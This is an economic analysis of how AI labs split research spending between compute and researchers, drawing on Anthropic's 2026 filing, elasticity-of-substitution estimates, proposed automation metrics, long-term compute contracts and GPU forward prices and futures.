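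Greenblatt's guess, mentioned earlier, gives labour a weight of 0.55 in research and compute 0.45. If these weights are right and Anthropic spent 59% of its research budget on compute, another dollar of labour would have added about 1.7 times as much research as another dollar of compute. Researchers would then have been the binding input, but Anthropic's staff costs are uncertain enough to change the ratio considerably.

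### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives much better figures for total spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense grew 3.8-fold, from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, to $16.286 billion.

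The filing broadly supports Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on research and inference compute in 2025. Anthropic spent $2.3 billion in the first half of the year and, judging by the reported growth in spending, about $2.1 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the fourth quarter the company received 67 to 69 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. If annual revenue was $4.5 billion, as Epoch AI assumes, compute cost about $2.9 billion in the fourth quarter and $7.3 billion in the year.

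The accounts are less useful for separating the cost of research from the cost of serving customers. Anthropic reportedly spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. This overlaps with the $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure, because the first figure groups spending by purpose and the second by what the company bought. Spending on GPUs that run experiments counts in both, spending on GPUs that serve customers counts only as compute, and researchers' salaries count only as research.

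Anthropic's operating costs limit how much its compute spending and its research and development expense can overlap. Adding its operating loss of $693 million to its revenue gives operating costs of about $17.0 billion. Compute and research and development add up to $18.7 billion, so at least $1.7 billion must be in both categories. The overlap could be as large as $8.9 billion if all compute was for research. Compute's share of research and development expense could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 92%.

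Payroll helps narrow this range. At the third-quarter rate of $1.7 billion, Anthropic's entire workforce would have cost $3.4 billion over six months. Even if all of it counted as research, and data and other research costs added $1.5 billion, research compute would still have been about $4.8 billion, or half of the research and development expense. Since many employees don't do research, compute's true share is probably higher.

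The amended filing shows how much prices can affect such shares. Nolan reports that total operating costs rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. Compute accounted for about $4.3 billion of the increase, and the charge for matching employees' donations for about $2 billion. Without stock awards and the other items that Anthropic leaves out of its adjusted results, compute rose from 61% of costs in the first half of the year to 68% in the third quarter. But Anthropic bought $5 billion of the third quarter's compute on expensive short-term contracts. If those contracts had cost half as much, compute would have been 61% of costs again. Anthropic doesn't disclose the premium it paid, so price alone might explain the whole rise in compute's share.

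For OpenAI, the best public figures are estimates. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. That implies about $17 billion in 2025, which OpenAI split roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Research compute would then have cost about $8 billion, up from $5 billion in 2024, even though its share of the total fell.

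### Inside research compute

Final training runs took only 10–23% of research compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a run from the amount of arithmetic it requires:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

For example, a run of 10²⁴ operations on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours at an MFU of 25%. At $2 an hour, the run costs $2.2 million. The cost falls to $1.2 million with an MFU of 35% and a price of $1.50, and rises to $5.6 million with an MFU of 15% and a price of $3. All these values are within the ranges Denain and Wu consider plausible for pretraining, so their percentages for the Chinese companies have wide margins of error.

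OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, about a tenth of its spending on research compute that year. If OpenAI divided its research compute efficiently, the cost-share rule implies that 1% more compute for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models would have helped the company about nine times as much as 1% more for final runs.

But a lab can't always buy compute for final runs and experiments separately. A final run needs a very large connected cluster for weeks or months, and researchers may use the same chips for experiments the rest of the time. If the lab sized its cluster for the final run, part of the recorded cost of experiments is really the cost of having enough chips for that run. The experiments may then be worth less than the lab appears to spend on them, unless it could easily have rented out the chips between runs.

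Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders' publications and from how the leaders' models behave. They can also train on a leading model's answers (distillation). Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for this purpose. MiniMax did spend the largest share on final runs, at 22.6%, but much of that figure depends on the video model Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the estimate for MiniMax falls to about 12%, close to those for OpenAI and Z.ai. The 12% figure is probably too low, because it excludes the Hailuo models' final training but still counts the experiments behind them.

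If followers need fewer experiments, extra research compute is worth more to a leader than to a company that can copy the leader. The leader has many possible directions to test and cannot learn from others which ones work. Three companies are too few to establish that followers need fewer experiments, and Z.ai spends about as large a share on exploration as OpenAI did.

### Compute for automated research

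Internal coding inference is the compute a lab uses to run AI systems that write code for its own staff. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which is equivalent to doubling about every 27 days.

The hundredfold increase is weak evidence of how large the share is now. The share must have started below 1%, or it would now exceed 100%. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would be a minor change in the budget, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% would shift about half of the compute from other uses to coding systems. If OpenAI's share is now close to the 12% that Anthropic reported for AI-driven research, it was about 0.12% six months earlier. It could then double only three more times before using nearly all of OpenAI's research compute, so growth at this rate would have to end soon.

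The company's growth can't explain the increase, because OpenAI measures coding inference relative to all its research compute. The simplest explanation is that its models became good enough for staff to give them much longer tasks. Staff may also use more inference than they need if their teams don't pay for it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that more efficient models need less compute for the same work, so the share could stop growing while automation continued.

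A small share of a lab's compute spending can be large compared with what it pays its researchers. In the earlier example, a lab spends $60 million on research compute and $40 million on researchers. If AI systems doing research use 12% of that compute, they cost $7.2 million, or 18% as much as the researchers. If the lab minimises its costs, 1% more of this AI labour would raise research output by about 0.07%, compared with 0.4% for 1% more researchers.

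These numbers describe only the effect of a small increase. AI systems could contribute much more in total than their 7% share of the budget suggests, just as a data centre would shut down without electricity even though power is only 7% of its cost. Anthropic seems to expect a large effect. Rijo reports that the company warned in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Chan and colleagues describe the threshold as making two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 average rate, in one year.

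Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a measurement, but it does fit the company's strategy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the original filing that using AI to improve AI is Anthropic's core business plan (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

If AI systems relieve a shortage of researchers, they will propose and prepare more experiments, which also need chips. Whether the extra inference displaces experiments depends on how fast the lab's total research compute is growing. With a fixed stock of chips, raising AI labour's share of research compute from 0.12% to 12% leaves 12% less for everything else. If total research compute doubles in the meantime, the remainder still grows by 76%.

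### The capital share of research spending

Chan and colleagues propose that labs report the "capital share" of their AI research and development spending:

capital share = research compute costs ÷ total research costs × 100.

A lab's total research costs include pay, compute and everything else it buys for research. When AI systems take over work from people, the capital share of these costs should rise, because more of the budget should go to compute and less to pay. This share is relatively easy to calculate because companies already track the costs for their budgets and taxes. It also reveals less about a lab's methods than a detailed breakdown of its compute would.

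Other changes can have the same effect. Suppose a lab spends $600 million on research compute, including $30 million on AI systems doing research, and $400 million on staff and other research costs.

| What changes | GPU-hours | AI labour's share of research compute | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 5% | 60% |
| The lab spends $200 million more on AI labour | +33% | 29% | 67% |
| The lab spends $200 million more on training runs | +33% | 4% | 67% |
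| GPU rents rise by a third | No change | 5% | 67% |
| Compute doubles and other costs rise by half | +100% | 5% | 67% |

The last row shows simple growth. A lab may be able to rent chips faster than it can recruit good researchers, so its capital share rises during an expansion even if people do the same work as before. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with how compute is divided among training, experiments, internal inference and customers. That would identify the automation in this example, but separating higher rents from the growth in the last row requires GPU-hours or prices.

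Automation can also leave the capital share unchanged. People may become more valuable as AI systems take over the tasks around them, because someone still has to choose research directions and check results. If the lab's other costs rose by a third along with its spending on AI labour, its capital share would still be 60%.

Switching from renting chips to buying them could also lower a laboratory's recorded compute cost, and with it the capital share, even if researchers had just as many chips and did the same work. Accounts spread the cost of a purchased chip over its life, and that cost doesn't include a cloud company's profit. Anthropic has mostly rented its compute, and its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, but Tully reports that it is starting to buy the chips for some of its data centres.

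Both sets of percentages calculated from Epoch AI's figures only approximate capital shares. The first leaves out research costs other than compute and pay, and the second includes some costs unrelated to research. The true capital shares of the two Chinese companies probably lie in between, unless much of their payroll is for work other than research.

Even a very high capital share wouldn't mean that AI research no longer needed people, because part of what labs spend on GPUs pays engineers at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Chan and colleagues mention a broader measure that would also count human labour throughout the supply chain, but it would be far harder to calculate than a measure based on one lab's research budget.

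### Long-term compute commitments

Contracts for future compute are evidence of what labs expect to need. Anthropic had $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Nearly all is for compute and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The table converts these amounts into yearly averages, assuming that the $447.5 billion includes the $69.8 billion due in the first 12 months.

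| Period | Average per year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, actual compute expense | $39 billion |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $30 billion |

These sums are large, but they imply slower growth than in the past. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and that its spending has grown about fourfold a year since. At that pace, it would be spending at an annual rate of about $160 billion by the third quarter of 2027 and more than $600 billion a year later. Anthropic must therefore expect either to sign many more contracts or to increase its spending more slowly. It estimates that arrangements without a fixed price could cost another $150–175 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks it will need more compute than it has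 arranged.

Many of the contracts have take-or-pay terms, under which Anthropic must pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. A simple example shows what signing one reveals. Suppose a GPU costs $2 an hour under a take-or-pay contract, and a lab thinks there is a probability q that it will need the GPU in any given hour. If it waits, it will have to pay a short-term price of s dollars whenever the need arises. The contract is cheaper if

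2 < q × s.

If the lab expects a short-term price of $4, it should sign when it is more than 50% sure it will need the GPU. If it expects $2.50, it has to be more than 80% sure. A lab may therefore commit because it expects a severe shortage or because it is very confident of its own demand, and the contract alone doesn't show which. Anthropic has experienced high short-term prices, and Nolan notes that the company plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

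The size of the commitments also depends on bargaining. A small cloud company may need a long guaranteed contract to borrow money for chips, so the lab may have to promise more than it wants to. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic and have also invested in it, so their contracts may reflect more than its need for compute. But Anthropic can also use each supplier's offer to bargain with the others. Parekh lists $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and more than $160 billion for chips from Broadcom in a draft of the filing. The amount for Google had risen to $121.3 billion by the November amendment.

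About $213.8 billion of the total, or 24%, is for arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. For a narrower group of seven contracts worth $630 billion, Tully puts the non-cancellable share at 70%, or $441 billion. Anthropic would be unlikely to accept fixed obligations of that size unless it expected compute to remain valuable for years. That expectation could be wrong, and a lab with too many take-or-pay contracts would have idle chips and less money for everything else.

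Contracts that last into the 2040s are probably better evidence about buildings and power than about chips. Companies typically lease AI chips for about five years, and today's chips will be obsolete long before 2045. Long leases on data centres make more sense if Anthropic expects sites with electricity to stay scarce while it replaces the hardware inside them several times.

None of this isolates spending on research. Anthropic describes the spending as supporting customers and internal use of Claude as well as research and model development, so expected sales alone could explain a large commitment. Such a commitment also can't show that compute will be scarcer than talent, because a lab can't sign a comparable contract for researchers. It can offer them stock that they earn over four years, but they can still leave, and it can't reserve in 2026 the people it will want to hire in 2030.

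## Can price data show whether compute can replace researchers?

As compute has become cheaper relative to researchers' pay, labs have used much more of it per researcher. If this is because compute can do some of a researcher's work, the two inputs are substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) above 1. A lab can then respond to a spike in GPU rents or pay by using more of the other input, so the spike is weak evidence about the limits of progress. If the inputs are complements (σ below 1), a lab that adds only one of them soon runs short of the other, and a price spike is more likely to reflect a real obstacle to progress.

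The answer also affects how far automated research could go with a fixed stock of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, algorithmic progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Under that condition, a fixed number of human researchers could also produce runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above 1, progress can accelerate even if ideas become somewhat harder to find. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending. If σ is exactly 1, adding AI researchers without adding compute would therefore bring only about a third of the returns to expanding both.

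### How Whitfill and Wu estimated σ

Whitfill and Wu assembled data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Public records covered only part of what they needed, so they filled the gaps with assumptions.

| Quantity | Main source | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook's headcounts | Researchers are a constant share of staff |
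| Pay | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), then job adverts and salary websites | Salary is 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute | Epoch AI's GPU rental rates, per unit of arithmetic | Which chips each company used each year |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models | No change in years without a major release |
| Research compute | None | One-third of training compute |

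The last assumption is the crudest. It takes the ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI's 2024 spending, a third as much on research compute as on training, and applies it to every company and year.

If a lab minimises its costs, the CES function introduced earlier implies that

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, L is staff, w is pay, r is the price of compute and ln is the natural logarithm. Whitfill and Wu fitted a straight line to this relationship, and its slope is σ. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute and compute per researcher rises 2.83-fold, σ is ln 2.83 / ln 2 = 1.5. If compute per researcher rises only 1.41-fold, σ is 0.5. They gave each company its own constant, so a lab that always uses a lot of compute per person does not distort the slope.

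Their second version, as mentioned earlier, uses the number of near-frontier experiments instead of research compute. They define this number as

E = x × K / T.

T is training compute, and x measures how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run is informative enough, x is 1,000. Because these experiments become more expensive as T grows, the equation gains a term:

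ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant.

As long as x stays the same over time, its value doesn't affect the estimate of σ.

### Why the two versions disagree

The first version gives a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. The second gives −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that compute and researchers must be used in fixed proportions. The table also shows how the estimates change with the data or method, with standard errors in brackets.

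| Data or method | σ, compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Adjusted compute price | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to predict relative pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in the underlying data, which raised the main standard errors to 0.66 for compute and 0.42 for frontier experiments. With these errors, the 95% ranges are about 1.3 to 3.9 for compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for frontier experiments. The ranges don't overlap, so random error alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

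An invented example shows how the same history can support both conclusions. A lab doubles its staff while its research compute and training compute each grow 5.66-fold and the price of compute halves relative to pay.

| | Compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per researcher | × 2.83 | × 0.5 |
| Price relative to pay | × 0.5 | × 2.83 |
| Spending relative to pay bill | × 1.41 | × 1.41 |
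| Implied σ | 1.5 | 0.67 |

Each frontier experiment needs 5.66 times as much compute as before, so it costs more even though compute is cheaper. The lab can run only as many of these experiments as before, and twice as many researchers now share them. Both columns describe the same purchases, so in both, the lab's spending on compute has risen by 41% relative to its pay bill. Under the model, a rising share of spending implies substitution if the input got cheaper, but implies that the lab could not easily do without the input if it got more expensive.

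Whitfill and Wu argue that if the first version were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate. It changed the estimate a lot, which they take as some evidence for the second version. But they had set research compute at a third of training compute, so the added variable was already part of what they wanted to explain. Adding it could shift the estimate even if the first version were correct.

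The second estimate also assumes that each company's number of frontier experiments stayed the same for the whole period, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Under this assumption, holding training compute constant also holds research compute constant, so compute per researcher can change only through headcount. The −0.10 therefore provides no independent information about experiments. It means only that when pay was 10% higher relative to the price of compute, a lab with the same training compute had about 1% more staff.

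### Trends, pay and the quality of researchers

Compute per researcher and relative pay both rose over the decade, and two rising series can produce a convincing slope without one causing the other. If compute per researcher grew by 60% a year because investors were enthusiastic, and relative pay happened to grow by 20% a year, the slope would be ln 1.6 / ln 1.2, or 2.58. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that growth in training compute explains much of the variation in their data. The data cover only four companies, which expanded at roughly the same time, so the effect of prices is hard to separate from everything else that changed.

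Better tools could also let each researcher make good use of more chips, which would lead labs both to buy more compute per person and to pay researchers more. Whitfill and Wu tried to exclude this effect by using only the part of relative pay that local wages for skilled workers predict, and their estimates barely changed. But local wages are a much weaker predictor of relative pay in the second version, and wages in technology centres may have risen with the AI boom.

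Errors in measuring pay could easily move σ across the line between substitutes and complements. Suppose that in the earlier example, where σ is 1.5, salary fell from 40% to 20% of total pay because stock became more valuable. Total pay would have quadrupled relative to the price of compute instead of doubling, and σ would be 0.75. Headcounts can cause the opposite error. If researchers fell from half of a lab's staff to a quarter as it hired salespeople, compute per researcher would have risen 5.66-fold and σ would be 2.5.

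Higher pay may also buy better researchers. If the researchers in the example became 41% more productive, pay per unit of work rose only 1.41-fold and compute per unit of work rose twofold, so σ would be 2. Researchers may differ greatly in quality. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one.

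The amounts of compute are uncertain too. Whitfill and Wu's method implies that OpenAI used roughly $30 million of research compute in 2024, but Whitfill cites a report by The Information that the company spent $1 billion on it that year, along with $700 million on salaries. If the estimates were off by the same proportion every year, the slope would not change, but there is no reason to expect that. Definitions of training also differ. The Information counts three-quarters of OpenAI's research and training spending as training, whereas Josh You of Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of the company's research and development compute.

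The one estimate for compute that falls below 1 may be too low, because Whitfill and Wu appear to have adjusted the price of compute for better algorithms but not its amount. They assume that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months and treat this as a fall in the price of compute. That is reasonable, since an experiment at a given level of capability then needs fewer chips. But better algorithms also increase the useful compute that each researcher has. If algorithms become twice as efficient in the example, adjusting the price alone lowers σ from 1.5 to 0.75, while adjusting both lowers it only to 1.25.

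Newer data would not settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems did no research before 2025. The same assumption is not safe for later years, so an updated study would have to count AI labour separately from staff and experimental compute. Whitfill also agrees that σ may change over time. In later work with Cunningham, he and Wu describe the results as inconclusive.

### Do useful experiments have to be large?

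Past spending makes strong complementarity between researchers and raw compute hard to believe. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown perhaps 100-million-fold and research labour perhaps 3,000-fold, so compute per unit of labour has grown about 30,000-fold. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 0.5 and research methods had stayed the same, spending on compute would have fallen about 30,000-fold relative to spending on researchers. Instead, compute now takes more than half of research spending at the labs with usable figures. Strong complementarity is more plausible if the scarce input is large experiments, because their number has not grown in the same way. Choosing between these two versions, raw compute and large experiments, requires evidence about how research works.

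Barnett's catalogue of 36 pretraining innovations suggests that large experiments are often unnecessary. He estimates that developers could have produced half of them with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They could also have produced half with no more than eight H100 GPUs. He concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

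But half of the innovations could account for more or less than half of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some innovations bring much larger gains at larger scales, so they can look modest in a small test. A method could even make a small model worse and a large one better. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the study's pretraining estimates as yearly efficiency gains of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, or about 8-fold and 98-fold over five years. If most of the gain comes from methods that work better at scale, researchers limited to small experiments might overlook the most important ideas.

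Forethought objected earlier that progress did not slow as these experiments became scarcer worldwide. But the number at each leading lab may have fallen less, or not at all. A lab that spends $100 million on a training run instead of $1 million can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the scale for another $50 million. If experiments did become scarcer at individual labs, progress could have continued because researchers had been the tighter constraint, or because they got better at learning from small tests.

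Forethought also argues that a lab needs only one successful route to better models. If large experiments are the bottleneck on one route, researchers can switch to another, design more informative tests or stop unpromising runs early. It thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. It bases this range on conversations with AI researchers and judgements about what abundant labour could achieve, not on measurements.

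Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at the leading labs about a scenario in which each employee is replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster. The interviews suggested that compute for experiments would probably become a bottleneck. Their expectation is compatible with a wide range of values for σ. Starting from a balanced mix, 900 times as much labour would make research 2 times as fast at σ = 0.5, 10 times at 0.83 and 30 times at 1. A researcher could reasonably call any of these outcomes a compute bottleneck, since all are far below 900.

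Even a correct value of σ would not capture how improvements accumulate. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* points out that the CES function describes how inputs combine at one moment. If this year's discoveries halve the compute an experiment needs, next year's researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Compute could therefore limit what extra researchers achieve this month, even if their work eases the shortage over several years. These savings help much less if useful experiments get larger as the frontier advances.

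### Asking managers

The survey of managers that Cunningham and colleagues propose would avoid many of the problems with pay and chip prices. Suppose a manager expects progress to be 1.2 times as fast with twice the researchers, 1.5 times with twice the compute, and 2 times with both. Under the CES function, the inputs are complements if the product of the first two answers is smaller than the third, and substitutes if it is larger. Here the product is 1.8, so the inputs are complements, and the three answers together imply a σ of exactly 0.5. The comparison works even if doubling both inputs would less than double progress, because the third answer already includes those diminishing returns.

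However, a small error in the manager's estimate can change the result. If the manager had said 1.4 instead of 1.2, the product would be 2.1 and the inputs would appear to be substitutes. Starting from a balanced mix, doubling one input raises progress 1.33-fold if σ = 0.5 and 1.46-fold if σ = 2, a difference few managers could detect. A tenfold increase would make the difference clear (1.8-fold versus 4.3-fold), but managers have less experience with increases that large.

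The survey is better suited to finding the binding input, because that doesn't require a precise σ. If the manager's lab spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on researchers, doubling compute raises progress by 0.83% per extra million dollars, compared with 0.5% for doubling researchers. Compute is therefore the binding input, unless hiring or chip delivery adds costs that the budget omits.

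### Randomised trials

A randomised trial, which Cunningham and colleagues consider ideal, would replace these opinions with measurements. Ho and Whitfill also favour randomly assigned compute budgets. In the simplest design, one group of teams works as usual, a second gets twice the compute, a third gets twice the researchers and a fourth gets both. Without random assignment, managers could give the most chips to the most promising projects, which would make compute look more productive than it is.

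If such a trial only doubled the inputs, it would need roughly 250 teams in each group to distinguish a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 2, assuming the output of similar teams typically varies by half of the average. Cutting compute sharply would be cheaper and more informative. Starting from a balanced mix, teams with a tenth of their usual compute would produce 18% of their usual output at σ = 0.5, 32% at σ = 1 and 43% at σ = 2. Fewer than ten teams in each group might then be enough, though the lab would have to accept slower progress from the teams with less compute.

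Replacing human researchers with AI labour, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, would lower the cost further. A lab can change the number of AI researchers immediately and give every team identical ones. But the result would apply to AI labour, which may need more or fewer experiments than people to make the same discovery. METR (2026) notes that AI agents may solve textbook problems well but be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms at the frontier. It also warns that experiments on researchers' productivity are very difficult to run accurately, even those that only compare work with and without AI help.

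Output is also hard to measure. A team with few chips might find many improvements that fail in large models, so counting its successful small tests would overstate its progress. The lab would have to test the best ideas from every group at full scale. Ho and Whitfill point out that this takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. A short trial could also make compute look more essential than it is, because teams need time to learn to work with less of it.

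A trial would identify a binding input only if it showed that an extra dollar spent on one input produced clearly more progress at full scale than an extra dollar spent on the other. If extra compute helped but extra researchers did not, compute would bind in the strict sense. If neither helped alone but both together did, the lab would be at a point where it needs them in fixed proportions. If both helped equally per dollar, neither would bind, whatever the value of σ.

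## Could these signals warn that the scarce input is about to change?

A trial like this could identify a lab's binding input at the time of the trial, but new chips, a shortage of training data, automated researchers or a better algorithm could soon change which input is binding. Prices and budgets can warn of such a change only if they move before it happens and move differently for different changes.

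### What each change should look like

The table shows the movements one would expect from four possible changes, each on its own.

| | Chip supply catches up | Usable data runs short | AI takes over research | A new method cuts compute needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU rents | Fall | Little change | Rise | Fall, then may rise |
| Utilization | Falls | Falls in training clusters | Rises, especially at night | Falls, then may recover |
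| Researchers' pay | Rises relative to rents | Rises for people who can make data | Rises for the best, falls for others | Rises for people who know the method |
| Data prices | Little change | Rise for comparable work | Rise for research tasks | Little change |
| Lab budgets | More GPU-hours per dollar | Data's share rises | AI labour uses more of research compute | Each training run costs less |
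| First sign | Construction of factories and data centres | Experts' hourly rates | Internal inference | Often none |
| Last sign | Average cost of long contracts | Data's share of reported costs | Research payroll | Size of long-term commitments |

A shortage of data would have little effect on rents because so much of the demand for GPUs comes from customers. Automated research would raise rents, since the AI systems and their experiments would both need chips. A method that cuts compute needs could eventually raise rents too. If each task needs half as much compute, total demand for chips exceeds its earlier level once people run more than twice as many tasks. Phillips traces this idea, the Jevons paradox, to a nineteenth-century economist's study of the coal industry.

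GPU rental prices adjust to the market at different speeds. Posted rates usually lag behind one-year contract prices, and SemiAnalysis considers utilization, not price, the best frequently updated measure of demand for on-demand GPUs. The average price a lab pays changes much more slowly. Suppose a lab rents all its chips on four-year contracts and a quarter of them expire each year. If the market rate doubles, the lab's average cost is only 12.5% higher six months later. Payroll also adjusts slowly because companies spread the cost of stock awards over several years. A new job offer reflects current conditions, but few offers become public.

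Chan and colleagues treat tests of AI systems on research tasks as leading indicators of automated research. These tests show which work AI could take over, while data on staffing and compute use show how much it has already taken over.

Two of the changes are easy to confuse because rents fall and idle capacity grows whether chip supply catches up or a new method reduces demand. If total spending on GPU rental doesn't depend on the price, rents change in proportion to demand divided by the number of chips. Rents then fall by 20% if demand doubles while the number of chips grows 2.5-fold, or if demand grows only 1.6-fold while the number of chips doubles. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs to know how many chips companies installed and how many they had expected. Even then, weak demand could come from a new method or from customers losing interest.

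Automated research also resembles a boom in customer demand, since both raise chip rents and fill clusters. A customer boom should lead labs to hire more of most kinds of staff, whereas automation should lead them to hire fewer junior researchers. But hiring changes slowly, and only the lab knows immediately which workloads its chips are running.

### Why the forward curve missed

A forward curve gives the future rental prices implied by contracts that customers can sign today. Silicon Data launched one for the A100, H100 and B200 in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026). The curve starts from term rates, the hourly prices for rentals of a fixed length. In principle, a 24-month rental should cost the same as a 12-month rental followed by another 12 months at the forward rate. If T₁₂ and T₂₄ are the term rates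 for 12 and 24 months, and we ignore interest, then

forward rate for the second year = 2 × T₂₄ − T₁₂.

If the 12-month rate is $5 an hour and the 24-month rate is $4.50, the forward rate for the second year is $4. Salas stresses in *Measuring AI Usage Supply-Demand* that a forward rate comes from observed prices and is not just a forecast. The forward rate also magnifies errors in those prices. If the true 24-month rate is $4.60, the second year costs $4.20, so a 10-cent error becomes a 20-cent error. Errors of this size are likely because most large contracts are private.

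In November 2025, Silicon Data's curve implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 an hour a year later. Its index was $7.21 by then, 84% higher. The public could not have used the curve as a warning in November 2025 anyway, because Silicon Data did not launch it until the following April.

Part of the error probably comes from how owners price long contracts. A guaranteed customer makes it easier to borrow money for chips, so owners give discounts for long terms even if they don't expect rents to fall. SemiAnalysis' H100 prices suggest that the discount is large. In the last quarter of 2024, a one-year contract cost about $2.00 an hour. On-demand rates fell from about $3.00 to $2.60 over the following year and averaged roughly $2.80, so the contract turned out to be 29% cheaper. If Silicon Data's term rates contained the same discount and its model did not remove it, owners and customers actually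 expected the B200 to rent for about $5.50, and the index still ended almost a third above that.

The rest of the error came from unexpected demand. Companies that signed contracts in the autumn of 2025 had watched rents fall for two years and knew that better chips were coming, but they did not foresee how quickly coding agents would spread. The November 2025 forecasts for other chips and other months were probably too low as well, but they would all have failed for the same reason, so together they should count as one failure.

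Forward prices for compute are also hard for traders to correct. If oil for delivery next year is too expensive, a trader can buy oil today, store it and sell it later. Nobody can store an unused GPU-hour. Someone who thought one-year GPU contracts were too cheap in 2025 would have had to rent a cluster and find tenants for it.

### What term rates imply now

Term rates for the B200 are again below the spot price, and the gap has widened. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that, according to Silicon Data, the spot price rose by 28% from May to November 2026, the 12-month rate by 22% and the 24-month rate by 14%. If the two term rates were equal in May, the implied price of the second year rose by only 6%. The companies signing these contracts therefore seem to think most of the recent increase is temporary.

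This does not mean they expect a glut. Under the same assumption, the second year of a contract signed in November costs 13% less than the first. The one-year price of an H100 fell by about 24% a year between 2023 and 2025, partly because the chip was aging. The curve therefore implies that the B200 will hold its value better than the H100 did. Even if the 24-month rate was already 5% below the 12-month rate in May, the second year would now be 22% cheaper than the first, still no steeper a drop than the H100's.

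Long contracts normally come with a discount, so a term rate above the on-demand price is more informative than one below it. Buyers who paid such premiums in spring 2026 turned out to be right, since B200 rents were much higher by November. But one-year H100 prices had already risen by 38% when the premiums became public, so the premiums were a sign that the shortage would continue but came too late to warn of its start.

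In July, Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, launched another kind of forward curve for the B200, H200 and A100 (Kalshi, 2026). It builds the curves from trades in its own contracts on weekly and monthly chip prices. People can make these bets without renting a cluster, so the discount for long rentals should affect these curves less. Kalshi says its curves have the accuracy of a crowd, but they are too new for a one-year test, and a market with few traders would reflect only a few opinions.

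### GPU futures

Futures could make forward prices easier to observe. CME Group, a large American derivatives exchange, announced GPU futures with Silicon Data in May 2026. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, the average number of hours in a month, for either an H100 or a B200. At $7.21 an hour, one B200 contract would cover about $5,300 of rent.

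The contracts pay out in cash. A startup that bought 100 B200 contracts at $7 an hour would receive $146,000 if the index reached $9. The payment would offset a higher rent but would not help the startup find GPUs if every provider had sold out. Futures prices could therefore understate a severe shortage, as posted prices do.

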